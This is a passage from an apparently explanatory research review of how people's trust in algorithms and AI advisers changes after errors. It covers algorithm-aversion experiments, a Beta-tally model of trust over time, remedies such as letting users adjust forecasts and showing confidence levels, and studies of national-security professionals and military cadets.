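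Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates beliefs about algorithms from feelings about them. In her model, an evaluator approves a piece of work if its expected quality, given its source and what she can see of it, is at least as great as *c*, her personal cost of accepting work from that source. An evaluator can be averse to algorithms because she thinks they do worse work, which lowers expected quality, or because she dislikes using them, which raises *c*. Seeing an algorithm err might have either effect. Publishing a good track record should win back someone whose beliefs have changed, but do little for someone whose *c* has risen.

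### Errors on easy tasks

People may also judge a machine harshly when it fails at something they could do themselves. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in 2006 with an automated aid for detecting targets. When the aid missed easy targets, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult cases, where help is most useful.

Anthis and colleagues found no significant penalty of this kind in people's bids for the diagram tool. But participants' general expectations of AI fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. An exploratory analysis also suggested that the penalty may exist among people who rarely or never consume content about AI.

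Their explanation is that people mind odd errors less when they can see the pattern. Participants saw the ten diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so they could easily notice that the tool failed on the simplest ones. Someone who knows where a tool fails can avoid using it there. Other odd errors are harder to predict. AI systems can fail to count the letters in common words, as Anthis and colleagues note, or to answer a riddle correctly after someone rewords it. An official who sees a chatbot miscount the members of a committee learns much less about where it will fail next.

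### People who choose again and again

Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, tested the 2015 explanation on 221,000 decisions by patients about insulin doses. If people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in themselves, patients should reduce their use of it after its mistakes by more than they increase it after their own, but the data showed that they reduced it by less.

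Lin then reproduced both results in a laboratory experiment. The asymmetry favoured the human when people made a single decision, as it had for Dietvorst and colleagues, but favoured the algorithm when they decided repeatedly.

Repeated choice may also correct an overreaction, because someone who abandons the algorithm keeps making her own mistakes. Suppose a patient's use of the algorithm falls by two percentage points after each of its errors and rises by three after each of hers, and that she errs twice as often per dose as it does. If she uses it for a share *p* of her doses, its errors lower her use in proportion to 2 × *p*, and hers raise it in proportion to 3 × 2 × (1 − *p*). The two balance when *p* is 75%. If she stops using the algorithm, each of her own errors moves her back towards it, so the hot stove effect is weaker for her than for a minister who drops a tool.

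Diabetes differs from politics in other ways that favour the algorithm. A blood-sugar reading soon shows whether a dose was wrong, and the patient bears the consequences herself. The patients in the data also had access to an algorithm, and those who disliked it most may have made little use of it from the start. The laboratory result matters because it shows the reversal without these peculiarities.

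*Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) cites Filiz and colleagues, who found that regular feedback on an algorithm's success rate can gradually make people less averse to it. It also cites Dietvorst's team, who found that aversion shrinks when users are allowed to adjust the forecasts a little.

Some experiments find no aversion to algorithms. Antoniou asked participants to judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct, telling them that the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the humans. She also describes an experiment by Germann and Merkle, whose participants cared mainly about investment returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as intermediary. According to Antoniou, early studies consistently found aversion, while later results are mixed.

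These null results are weak evidence about reactions to failure, because Antoniou's participants had not watched an algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's control groups also did not avoid the model before seeing it err. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Prahl and Van Swol found in 2017 that people relied less on an algorithm's advice after it made an error.

### When people never learn the outcome

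*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how 377 Americans revised their beliefs after AI advice. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is the unknown way in which the AI arrives at its advice.) Participants saw 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave its advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could change their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases and their revised answers in 66%, so they would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more.

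Kovach and colleagues identified 3,122 cases in which the AI seemed to a participant to have made an obvious mistake. In each case, the participant had changed at least one answer earlier in the experiment, was at least 90% sure, and moved by five points or less when the AI disagreed. On the next photograph, participants changed their answer 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% otherwise.

Most of this apparently sharp loss of trust comes from who was in the comparison. Someone who seldom follows the AI's advice will reject it on one photograph and probably on the next, without having lost any trust in between. When Kovach and colleagues controlled for differences between participants, between rounds and in the advice itself, the drop shrank to 0.7 of a percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.18). The distance people moved towards the AI's advice did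 fall significantly, but also by only 0.7 of a point.

Participants never learned the true ages, so an "obvious mistake" was only advice they felt sure was wrong, and that confidence often faded. When nobody confirms an error, people can doubt themselves instead of the AI. Among participants who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% after the AI's advice contradicted them.

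Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the feedback directly. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the condition. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants gave in.

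| Setting for the fifth conversation | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, outcomes revealed, participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| AI, outcomes hidden, participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| AI, outcomes revealed, participant sure and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| AI, outcomes hidden, participant sure and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
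| AI, outcomes revealed, participant sure | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Human, outcomes revealed, participant sure | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When participants did not learn the right answers, a chatbot that got four out of four questions wrong was not measurably less influential. The difference in influence between the always-wrong chatbot (48%) and the always-right one (38%) was within the range of chance. When participants did learn the answers, they relied on the always-wrong chatbot much less, but it still changed 61% of minds on questions where people were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

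In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions. The AI had 35 percentage points less influence when it had been right only half the time than when it had always been right. For the human adviser, the difference was 6 points, which was not statistically significant. This resembles the 2015 finding, in that reliance on the machine depended far more on its record than reliance on the human did.

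But dislike of machines is an unlikely reason for the AI's larger loss of influence. Of the people who talked to a human, 53% thought they were talking to an AI. The humans also had less influence to lose, since they won only half of the disagreements in the first conversation, against 83% for the AI. After a record of being right half the time, the AI still changed minds slightly more often than the human did.

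Participants in the first experiment were also poor at telling why the adviser was wrong. They gave the always-wrong chatbot similar ratings for having made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and for having been instructed to mislead them (5.9). Betrayal aversion may therefore depend on a judgment that chatbot users make badly.

The first three experiments used psychology students, and the chatbots argued for assigned positions, which is a harsher test than ordinary advice from an honest but fallible system. A forecasting system that shows only a probability would probably be less persuasive. In the third experiment, a bare statement of the answer persuaded 17% of participants, while a full conversation persuaded 42%.

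### Why the results differ

People generally rely less on an algorithm after learning that it has erred. Experiments found this with statistical models in 2015 and with diagram tools and chatbots in 2026. The insulin patients also used the algorithm less after it made mistakes, but this drop was smaller than the increase after their own mistakes. Trust in machines tends to start high. Dietvorst's control groups had more confidence in the model than in people, and Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that lay people gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm, though professionals did not. In both the 2015 and 2026 experiments, errors reduced trust in the machine to about the level of trust in the human, and rarely far below it.

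The studies disagree about whether people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after an error, and part of the reason is how they let people respond. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster. When people have almost equal confidence in two forecasters, a small loss of confidence in one can reverse their choice. In the first experiment, confidence in the model fell by about half a point on the five-point scale, while the share choosing it fell by about 40 percentage points. Anthis's participants could lower their bids by a cent or two, and those who saw five errors bid only a few cents less than those who saw one.

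In an institution, different people face these two kinds of choice. An analyst who uses a forecasting tool every day can rely on it a little less after a bad week, and may return to it after making errors of her own. The minister who decides whether to renew the contract usually chooses once, between keeping the tool and dropping it. The minister's choice is much closer to the design in which experimenters found the strongest aversion, so a public error probably threatens the contract more than it threatens analysts' daily use of the tool.

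Ministries also get different feedback from participants in a laboratory. Many political forecasts take months to resolve, and until then their users are like the participants who never learned the right answers and kept trusting a bad adviser. When feedback arrives, it may be a news story about a failure. Dietvorst, Anthis and Jones all showed people who received feedback an adviser's good and bad results in the proportions in which they occurred, so none of the three tested what people do when they see only the failures.

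## Do early errors do more damage, and what restores trust?

An error in the first few uses of a system tends to cause a larger immediate drop in trust than the same error after a long run of successes. Most of this difference disappears if the person keeps using the system. If the early error makes them stop, the harm lasts because they no longer see the successes that could restore their trust, which is known as the hot stove effect.

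Most research on trust in automation can't show how trust changes after an error, because it measured trust only once, at the end of an experiment. Lee and Moray's 1992 experiments were an early exception. They tracked people's trust as they ran a simulated pasteurisation plant whose equipment sometimes failed. In their model, as Guo and Yang summarise it, trust at any moment depends on trust a moment earlier, how well the task is going, and whether the automation has failed. A fault can therefore keep trust lower even after someone has fixed it.

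Lee and See argued in a 2004 review that designers should aim to match people's trust to what a system can do, rather than maximize it. A remedy that only raises trust can make decisions worse, because people will also follow bad advice more often. A good remedy gets people to follow good advice more often and still reject bad advice.

### The same error at task 2 and at task 20

Guo and Yang's tally shows how the timing of an error could matter. Call the running count of good experience α and the count of bad experience β. Trust after any task is then:

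trust = α / (α + β)

Guo and Yang model a person's trust as a Beta distribution with average α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount, *s*, to α, and each failure adds a different amount, *f*, to β. People differ in their starting values of α and β and in the sizes of *s* and *f*. Most participants started out leaning towards trust, with α larger than β.

In this example, a person starts with α = 80 and β = 20, which gives a trust of 80%. Her weights are those in Guo and Yang's illustration, *s* = 20 and *f* = 50, and the system she uses gets every task right except one.

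Suppose the error comes at task 2. The success at task 1 raises α to 100, so her trust is 100/120, or 83%. The failure raises β from 20 to 70, and her trust falls to 100/170, or 59%. Every later success adds 20 to α, so α is 460 after task 20 and her trust is 460/530, or 87%.

Now suppose the error comes at task 20. Nineteen successes have raised α to 460, so her trust is 460/480, or 96%. The failure raises β to 70 and lowers her trust to 460/530, which is again 87%.

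| After task | Trust if the error comes at task 2 | Trust if the error comes at task 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 59% | 86% |
| 5 | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 19 | 86% | 96% |
| 20 | 87% | 87% |
| 40 | 92% | 92% |

Trust falls by 25 percentage points immediately after the early error and by 9 after the late one. The early fall is larger because the record is much shorter at that point, not because failures carry extra weight. If failures and successes both had a weight of 20, the early fall would still be about three times the late one, at roughly 12 points against 4. From task 20 onwards, when both errors have happened, trust is the same in the two cases because the model only counts successes and failures, not their order.

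Trust can be slow to recover. After the early error, she needs 13 successes in a row to get back above the 83% she had before it. After the late error, she needs 58 to get back to 96%, because she has to return to a higher level. Guo and Yang's participants did 100 tasks in about an hour, so their trust could recover within minutes. A ministry that learns the outcome of one important forecast a month would need more than a year to see 13 successes.

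Suppose also that she drops any tool she trusts less than 70%. Her trust stays well above 70% after the late error but falls well below it after the early one, so she drops a tool that she would have trusted at 72% again after four more successes. That risk is a reason for a fixed trial period in which nobody may cancel the tool over a single ordinary error.

The tally describes most people well. Guo and Yang predicted each participant's trust from their first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model, although Guo and Yang had altered that model to use only the automation's record. The trust of some participants, whom they call oscillators, swung in ways the tally did not capture. Four others reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did. A leader like these four would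 probably reject a system whether or not it made an early error.

Models in which old experience fades lead to a different conclusion about late errors. In a simplified version, trust moves a tenth of the way towards 100% after each success and a tenth of the way towards zero after each failure. Someone who starts at 80% and sees the error at task 2 falls from 82% to 74%, then reaches 96% by task 20. Someone who sees the error at task 20 falls from 97% to 88%. The two errors do similar damage when they happen, but the late one would appear more damaging in a questionnaire given after task 20.

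### What happened when researchers moved the error

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), people steered a robot along a course while doing other tasks, and their pay depended on their performance. The robot could drive itself, but its reliability dropped at different points in the run. Participants rated their trust both during the run and at the end. Early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from later drops, and the loss of trust from early drops did not show up in the questionnaires at the end. The main experiment had only 12 participants, according to co-author Yanco's slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, so it is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect. But the tally would lead us to expect these hidden early losses.

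The results of a larger experiment seem at first to support the opposite conclusion. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, with an AI system's verdict on whether each image was dangerous. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. For most participants the AI raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or a random one, and for the rest it made no mistakes. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

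Trust averaged 3.11 when the false alarm came first and 3.01 when it came last. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. In the military setting, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe error on the last image than after no error.

These results are weaker evidence for a special effect of late errors than they appear. Participants gave a rating only after the last image, so those who saw the error first had 13 correct verdicts to help restore their trust, and any sharp early fall would have gone unrecorded. One participant's opinion "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Among people who saw an error, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047). Freel and colleagues do not list the most direct comparison, between a severe error on the first image and the same error on the last, among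 their significant differences.

Mild errors had almost no effect on final trust. In the military setting, the published differences imply that people who saw a mild error on the first image ended up within 0.07 points of those who saw no error. Those who saw it on the last image ended up about 0.1 points above the no-error group, which is presumably noise. The tally roughly fits this result, since its final rating doesn't depend on when the error came. But it doesn't account for severity, and a severe error that has only just happened seems to do extra harm. In the social media setting, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.55 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The experiment had only about 23 people in each group, too few to establish that moderators are more forgiving than soldiers.

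Earlier experiments with robots also conflict. Freel and colleagues cite one by Rossi and others in which severe errors hurt trust more at the start than at the end, and another in which a failure at the end did the most damage. They also describe work by Parasuraman in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Most such experiments stage a single failure, but robots can fail repeatedly during one job, as Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) point out in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*.

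The effect of early errors may also depend on how much the user knows. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) varied whether people saw an image classifier's errors at the beginning or the end. Early errors caused a lasting loss of trust among people who knew the subject well. Novices tended to rely on the classifier too much because they couldn't recognise its errors. If that holds for forecasting, a ministry's country specialists are the most likely to reject a tool that makes errors in its first week, and their colleagues will probably listen to them.

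People also form their views quickly. In a virtual-reality experiment, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence. Someone who decides after five tasks in effect leaves out the other 15 in the table above, and at task 5 the early error still looks damaging.

Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could arrange a system's outputs so that a session ends well. A vendor could get better ratings for the same record by putting its tool's mistakes at the start of a demonstration and its successes at the end, so a buyer should ask for the complete log and score it.

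### Letting people adjust the forecast

The remedy with the best evidence is to let users change the algorithm's forecasts a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast school pupils' percentiles on a maths test or the ranking of US states by airline passengers. Participants learned the model's average error, then chose between its forecasts and their own. Some could use the model's forecasts only unchanged, while others could adjust each one by a limited amount.

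| Task and number of people | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could adjust it slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Maths percentiles (288) | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) |
| Airline ranks (1,040) | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) |
| Maths percentiles (816) | 47% | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. People used about half or two-thirds of the change they were allowed. For example, those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average.

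A fourth experiment, with 818 people, tested what happens after errors. In a first round of ten forecasts, some participants had to accept the model's forecasts, and others could adjust them. Everyone then learned the size of their average error. Only the people who couldn't adjust the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been slightly better than the others'. When everyone chose a method for the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been able to.

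So a little control helped people keep their trust after bad news, and it also made them more willing to give that control up. Participants may have felt responsible for forecasts they had adjusted. The robot experiments in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) offer some support for this, because people's trust depended more on their own actions than on how the robot performed.

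Decisions improved too, but only because people used a model that forecast better than they did. In the second round, people who used their own forecasts had an average error of 24.5, against 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles. The difference between the last two is well within chance, and larger adjustments increased the error. In the airline task, people who could freely rewrite 10 of the model's 20 forecasts chose the model just as often as those limited to small changes, but did no better than people who could not change it.

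The same remedy would presumably raise reliance on a poor model. Dietvorst and colleagues tested only two reasonably good models, and say they can't be sure people would accept a much worse one. Users who stay satisfied after bad feedback may also be slower to notice when a system has deteriorated. The remedy therefore suits a tool whose accuracy has already been compared with that of the people it will advise.

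If a probability forecast is calibrated and a person moves it by *d* without adding any information, the expected Brier score worsens by *d*². An official who shifts every forecast by five percentage points therefore adds 0.0025 to the score. The gap between the best specialised AI systems and an ordinary human forecaster is about 0.041 on Harford's figures, some 16 times as large. Shifting every forecast by ten points would add 0.01, about a quarter of the gap.

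A tight cap on adjustments has a drawback when staff have information the system lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and others, which found that forecasters in supply-chain companies improved forecasts when they made large adjustments but not when they made small ones. An analyst with a secret source may be right to move a forecast from 20% to 70%. A ministry could let her do so but require a written reason and score her changes separately.

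### Calling the algorithm the normal method

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suggest that people judge an algorithm's errors harshly partly because the algorithm is the newer method. Their 1,199 participants each read one of two invented cases, in which either a college had to identify applicants who would fail to graduate or a manufacturer had to find faulty loudspeakers. Depending on the version, either people or an algorithm normally did the job. The normal method had been in place for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the system depended on it.

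Participants then learned that either the human or the algorithm had done badly in a test, missing 16 of 30 failing students or 12 of 30 faulty speakers. The participants said which method the institution should use in future.

| Case | Who normally does the job | Still recommended the human after the human's errors | Still recommended the algorithm after the algorithm's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
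| College admissions | People | 55% | 11% |
| College admissions | Algorithm | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | People | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7% | 31% |

Making the algorithm the normal method eliminated the bias against it in one case and reversed the bias in the other, mostly because people became less tolerant of human error. In the admissions case, support for an erring algorithm rose by 8 percentage points, while support for an erring human fell by 37. People still rated the algorithm's errors as more serious than the human's. On a scale from 1 to 6, the seriousness of the algorithm's errors in that case fell only from 5.01 to 4.91, while that of the human's rose from 4.23 to 4.60.

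These results don't show that the framing improves decisions. The cases were hypothetical, and participants learned how badly one method had done in the test but not how the other would have done. The framing also works for any algorithm, good or bad. Some of the effect may be sensible, since ten years of use and 85% adoption are evidence that a method works, and replacing something a system depends on is costly. An official who called a six-month-old tool the conventional method would be inventing that evidence. Where the description is true, though, the result suggests that an AI system's first public error will usually reduce trust in it more than the same error ten years later, when those who want to switch to human judgment may be the ones who have to justify their choice.

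### Saying where the system is weak

A more honest remedy is to tell users when the system is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people to judge from descriptions whether each of 40 real Californians earned more than $80,000. Most participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They had already seen it get two of ten practice questions wrong, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right.

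One group saw only the AI's suggestions. Another also learned that the AI was right 80% of the time. A third saw the AI's confidence in each suggestion. A fourth saw how often the AI had been right about similar people, as calculated by a second model trained on the AI's mistakes.

People working alone got 78.0% of the answers right. Those who saw only the AI's suggestions got 79.0%, and those who also saw its general accuracy got 79.6%, but neither improvement was significant. Adding the AI's confidence levels raised the score to 82.5%, and adding its accuracy on similar cases raised it to 81.5%. Both gains were significant. In these last two groups, the human and the AI together did slightly better than the AI would have done alone, which none of Dietvorst's adjustments clearly achieved.

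Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the extra information gave a proper warning in four of them and was misleadingly reassuring in the other four. The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed a suggestion, compared with the group that saw only the suggestions. The odds are the chance of following a suggestion divided by the chance of not following it, so someone who follows 80% of suggestions would follow 89% if their odds doubled.

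| Information shown | AI right | AI wrong, with a warning | AI wrong, with false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct 80% of the time" | × 1.3 | × 1.4 (not significant) | × 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence in this suggestion | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar cases | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

The general accuracy figure made people somewhat more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, though the rise was significant only when it was right. The more specific information helped people follow good suggestions and reject bad ones that came with a warning, but it also made them more likely to accept bad ones that came with false reassurance. Across the eight errors, the two effects on bad suggestions roughly cancelled out, and the overall gain came from people following the AI more when it was right. How much the remedy helps in practice will depend on how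 many of a system's errors come with a warning, and the second model, which had to spot the first one's mistakes, was right only 66% of the time.

A probability forecast already includes a confidence level, but most users would not know how accurate the system has been on similar cases. A minister could read, for example, that a system gives a ceasefire a 90% chance of holding, and that events it rated at 90% in past conflicts happened 70% of the time.

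Participants' answers about how much they trusted and understood the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though their behaviour did. Similarly, in Desai's robot experiment, displaying the robot's confidence in its own performance didn't change trust, but people made better choices about when to let it drive. Yanco found that the display also increased their workload, and recommends showing it only when the robot is failing. A department that judged such a warning system by a staff survey on trust would miss its effect on behaviour.

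### Explanations and apologies

Explanations can protect trust, but there is much less evidence that they improve decisions. In an experiment by Kox (2024), 82 people went on a virtual military mission with a robot that left the planned path. Their trust fell if the robot gave no explanation but stayed stable if it explained the change, and the explanation didn't increase the workload they reported.

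The robot's detour made the mission go better than planned for some participants and worse for others. The outcome affected trust by about the same amount with or without an explanation. So the explanation seems to have supported trust to a similar degree whether the robot's decision was good or bad, which is worrying in a remedy for lost trust. An explanation may still be useful where a sudden loss of trust would be dangerous, such as in the middle of an operation.

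Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize*, found that a delayed attempt to repair trust worked better than an early one, in line with previous research. A delayed apology may be fresher in a person's mind when she next decides whether to follow the robot. If the same holds for institutions, a vendor's apology just before a contract review would do more than one on the day of the scandal, though nobody seems to have tested that with contracts. Nayyar and Wagner also note that people can trust robots more than the robots' abilities justify. A well-timed apology could make that worse, because it can restore trust without any change to the robot.

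Freel and colleagues cite a study by Correia and others in which attempts to repair trust, including explanations, became largely ineffective once a social robot's error had serious consequences. They add that repair works best when the error is moderate and recoverable, unlike a public failure that kills people, and when visible improvement follows.

An explanation for a failed forecast is most useful to a leader when her staff can check it. Suppose a vendor says its system missed a coup because a news feed had been down for four days. If so, the system's other forecasts from those days should also be unusually poor, and its forecasts from the weeks before and after should not be. Staff can check both predictions against the record in an afternoon. If they hold up, the ministry has a reason to distrust the forecasts from those four days and keep trusting the rest.

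## Do officials, officers and executives react as experimental volunteers do?

Most of the people in the experiments on trust after errors were students or online volunteers, who played admissions officers or ranked states by air traffic. Ministers and generals may react differently, because they have spent decades forming their own judgment, they may have relevant knowledge that the system lacks, and people may die if they get it wrong. Researchers have tested some comparable professionals, mostly in national security and public policy. Few of these tests involved an AI error, so they mainly measure how professionals treat algorithmic advice before it has failed.

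### Professionals who discount everyone's advice

The fourth experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 lay people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Most of the professionals worked for the US government as employees or contractors. Their average age was 46, and 67 of them were men. They made forecasts at work more often than the lay group, averaging 3.73 against 2.29 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day").

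All participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. The numbers in the advice were the same for everyone, but some people read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it came from another person or, for the forecasts, from the average of a forecasting tournament.

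Logg and colleagues measured the weight each person gave the advice by dividing how far they moved towards it by the gap between it and their first estimate. Someone who first says 40%, hears 20% and settles on 35% has moved 5 of those 20 points, so the weight is 25%.

Lay people gave more weight to the same number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the 30% typical in research on advice. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice from people, but the lay people were more accurate with advice from an algorithm, because they used it and the professionals mostly didn't.

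The professionals ignored the human forecasters too, so confidence in their own judgment is a likelier cause than aversion to algorithms. In another of these experiments, 88% of volunteers chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Logg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which experienced attorneys took less advice on a verdict than law students did.

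The experiment was too small to establish that the professionals treated the two sources alike. Only 61 of them answered every question, so about 30 heard from each source. If their answers varied as much as those in the first experiment, a comparison on one question would reliably detect only a gap of about 26 points or more, and the gap among volunteers in the first experiment was 15 points. Using four questions makes smaller gaps easier to detect. The difference between professionals and lay people was statistically significant (p = 0.025), so the professionals probably favoured the algorithm less than lay people did, but they may still have favoured it a little.

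The loss of accuracy is also less certain because the advice was not very good. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Tesla missed the target by 3,770 cars, and the cyber sanctions, which the advice gave a 12% chance, came two days before the deadline. Three questions with outcomes this close can't show that professionals generally lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms.

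An official who gives AI advice little weight cannot rely on it much less when it errs. Her daily decisions might hardly change after a public failure, even if she tells colleagues she always doubted it.

### Soldiers and AI targeting advice

The largest experimental study of military users is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It reports two experiments that tested a close replica of a real AI target-recommendation system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

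In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes the results of a study conducted with two other researchers. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. That gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

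Volunteers usually start out trusting an algorithm more than a person and change their minds when it errs. These soldiers trusted a person more from the start. The stakes probably explain some of the difference, since volunteers ranking states by air traffic aren't putting lives at risk.

Press reports on Israel's campaign in Gaza said that operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI system that identifies suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds, according to a paper quoted in the comments under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a later *Washington Post* investigation and concludes that the story of operators having only seconds was probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. If so, reliance on Lavender depended more on the commanders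 who set those levels than on the operators. The quoted passage also says Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the campaign's early weeks. People who consider a few scenarios in an experiment can take more care over each one than people who face that many.

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then heard a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong. Some sources were described as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

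The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022 as part of Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey.

| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (estimate, easy rounds) | 8% | 18% |
| "AI is more accurate than people": agreed minus disagreed | −7 points | +27 points |
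| "AI is sinister": agreed minus disagreed | −33 points | +7 points |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Some of that difference reflects skill, because the public's 52% is about what guessing between two answers would achieve. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept a recommendation, and looks gullible when it is wrong. But the cadets still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

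Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source had been extensively tested, whereas young members of the public took almost no notice of the testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. A habit of asking how well a system has been tested would be useful after a public failure, when a leader needs to know whether the error was typical.

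Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% of rounds for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which makes about 524 rounds with an AI, and the analysis includes 516. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice. That would explain why both groups appear to have rejected about nine in ten of the AI's correct recommendations. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that cadets resist bad advice, but poor evidence about whether they refuse good advice.

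Rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Some soldiers may pay little attention to decision aids. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments that led the researchers to question the assumption, shared by optimists and pessimists about these tools, that soldiers will pay attention to them.

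### Does experience with AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants were members of the general public and only the scenario came from national security, though policy writers sometimes cite the study as evidence about national security decisions.

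One study found that people relied on the AI more as their background in AI increased, until their reliance levelled off. People with the least background were slightly reluctant to rely on it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to follow it when it was wrong, and those who knew the most were better judges of when to follow it. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have.

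If the curve holds for ministers, the risk of over-reliance would be greatest in an office whose staff have used a chatbot for a few months without noticing a serious mistake. But the upper end of the curve is weak evidence about real expertise, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly, and the measure of background gave four times as much weight to familiarity and use as to knowledge. Among the cadets, 33 of 236 got both questions right.

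The public sample also dates from 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison with 2025 is still fair because the task requires no knowledge of AI and most people's understanding has changed little. That is doubtful, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and many people have since learned from using it that an AI can be confidently wrong.

### What officers say would earn their trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers much closer to command than cadets are (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). They were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military will choose its generals and admirals from officers like them.

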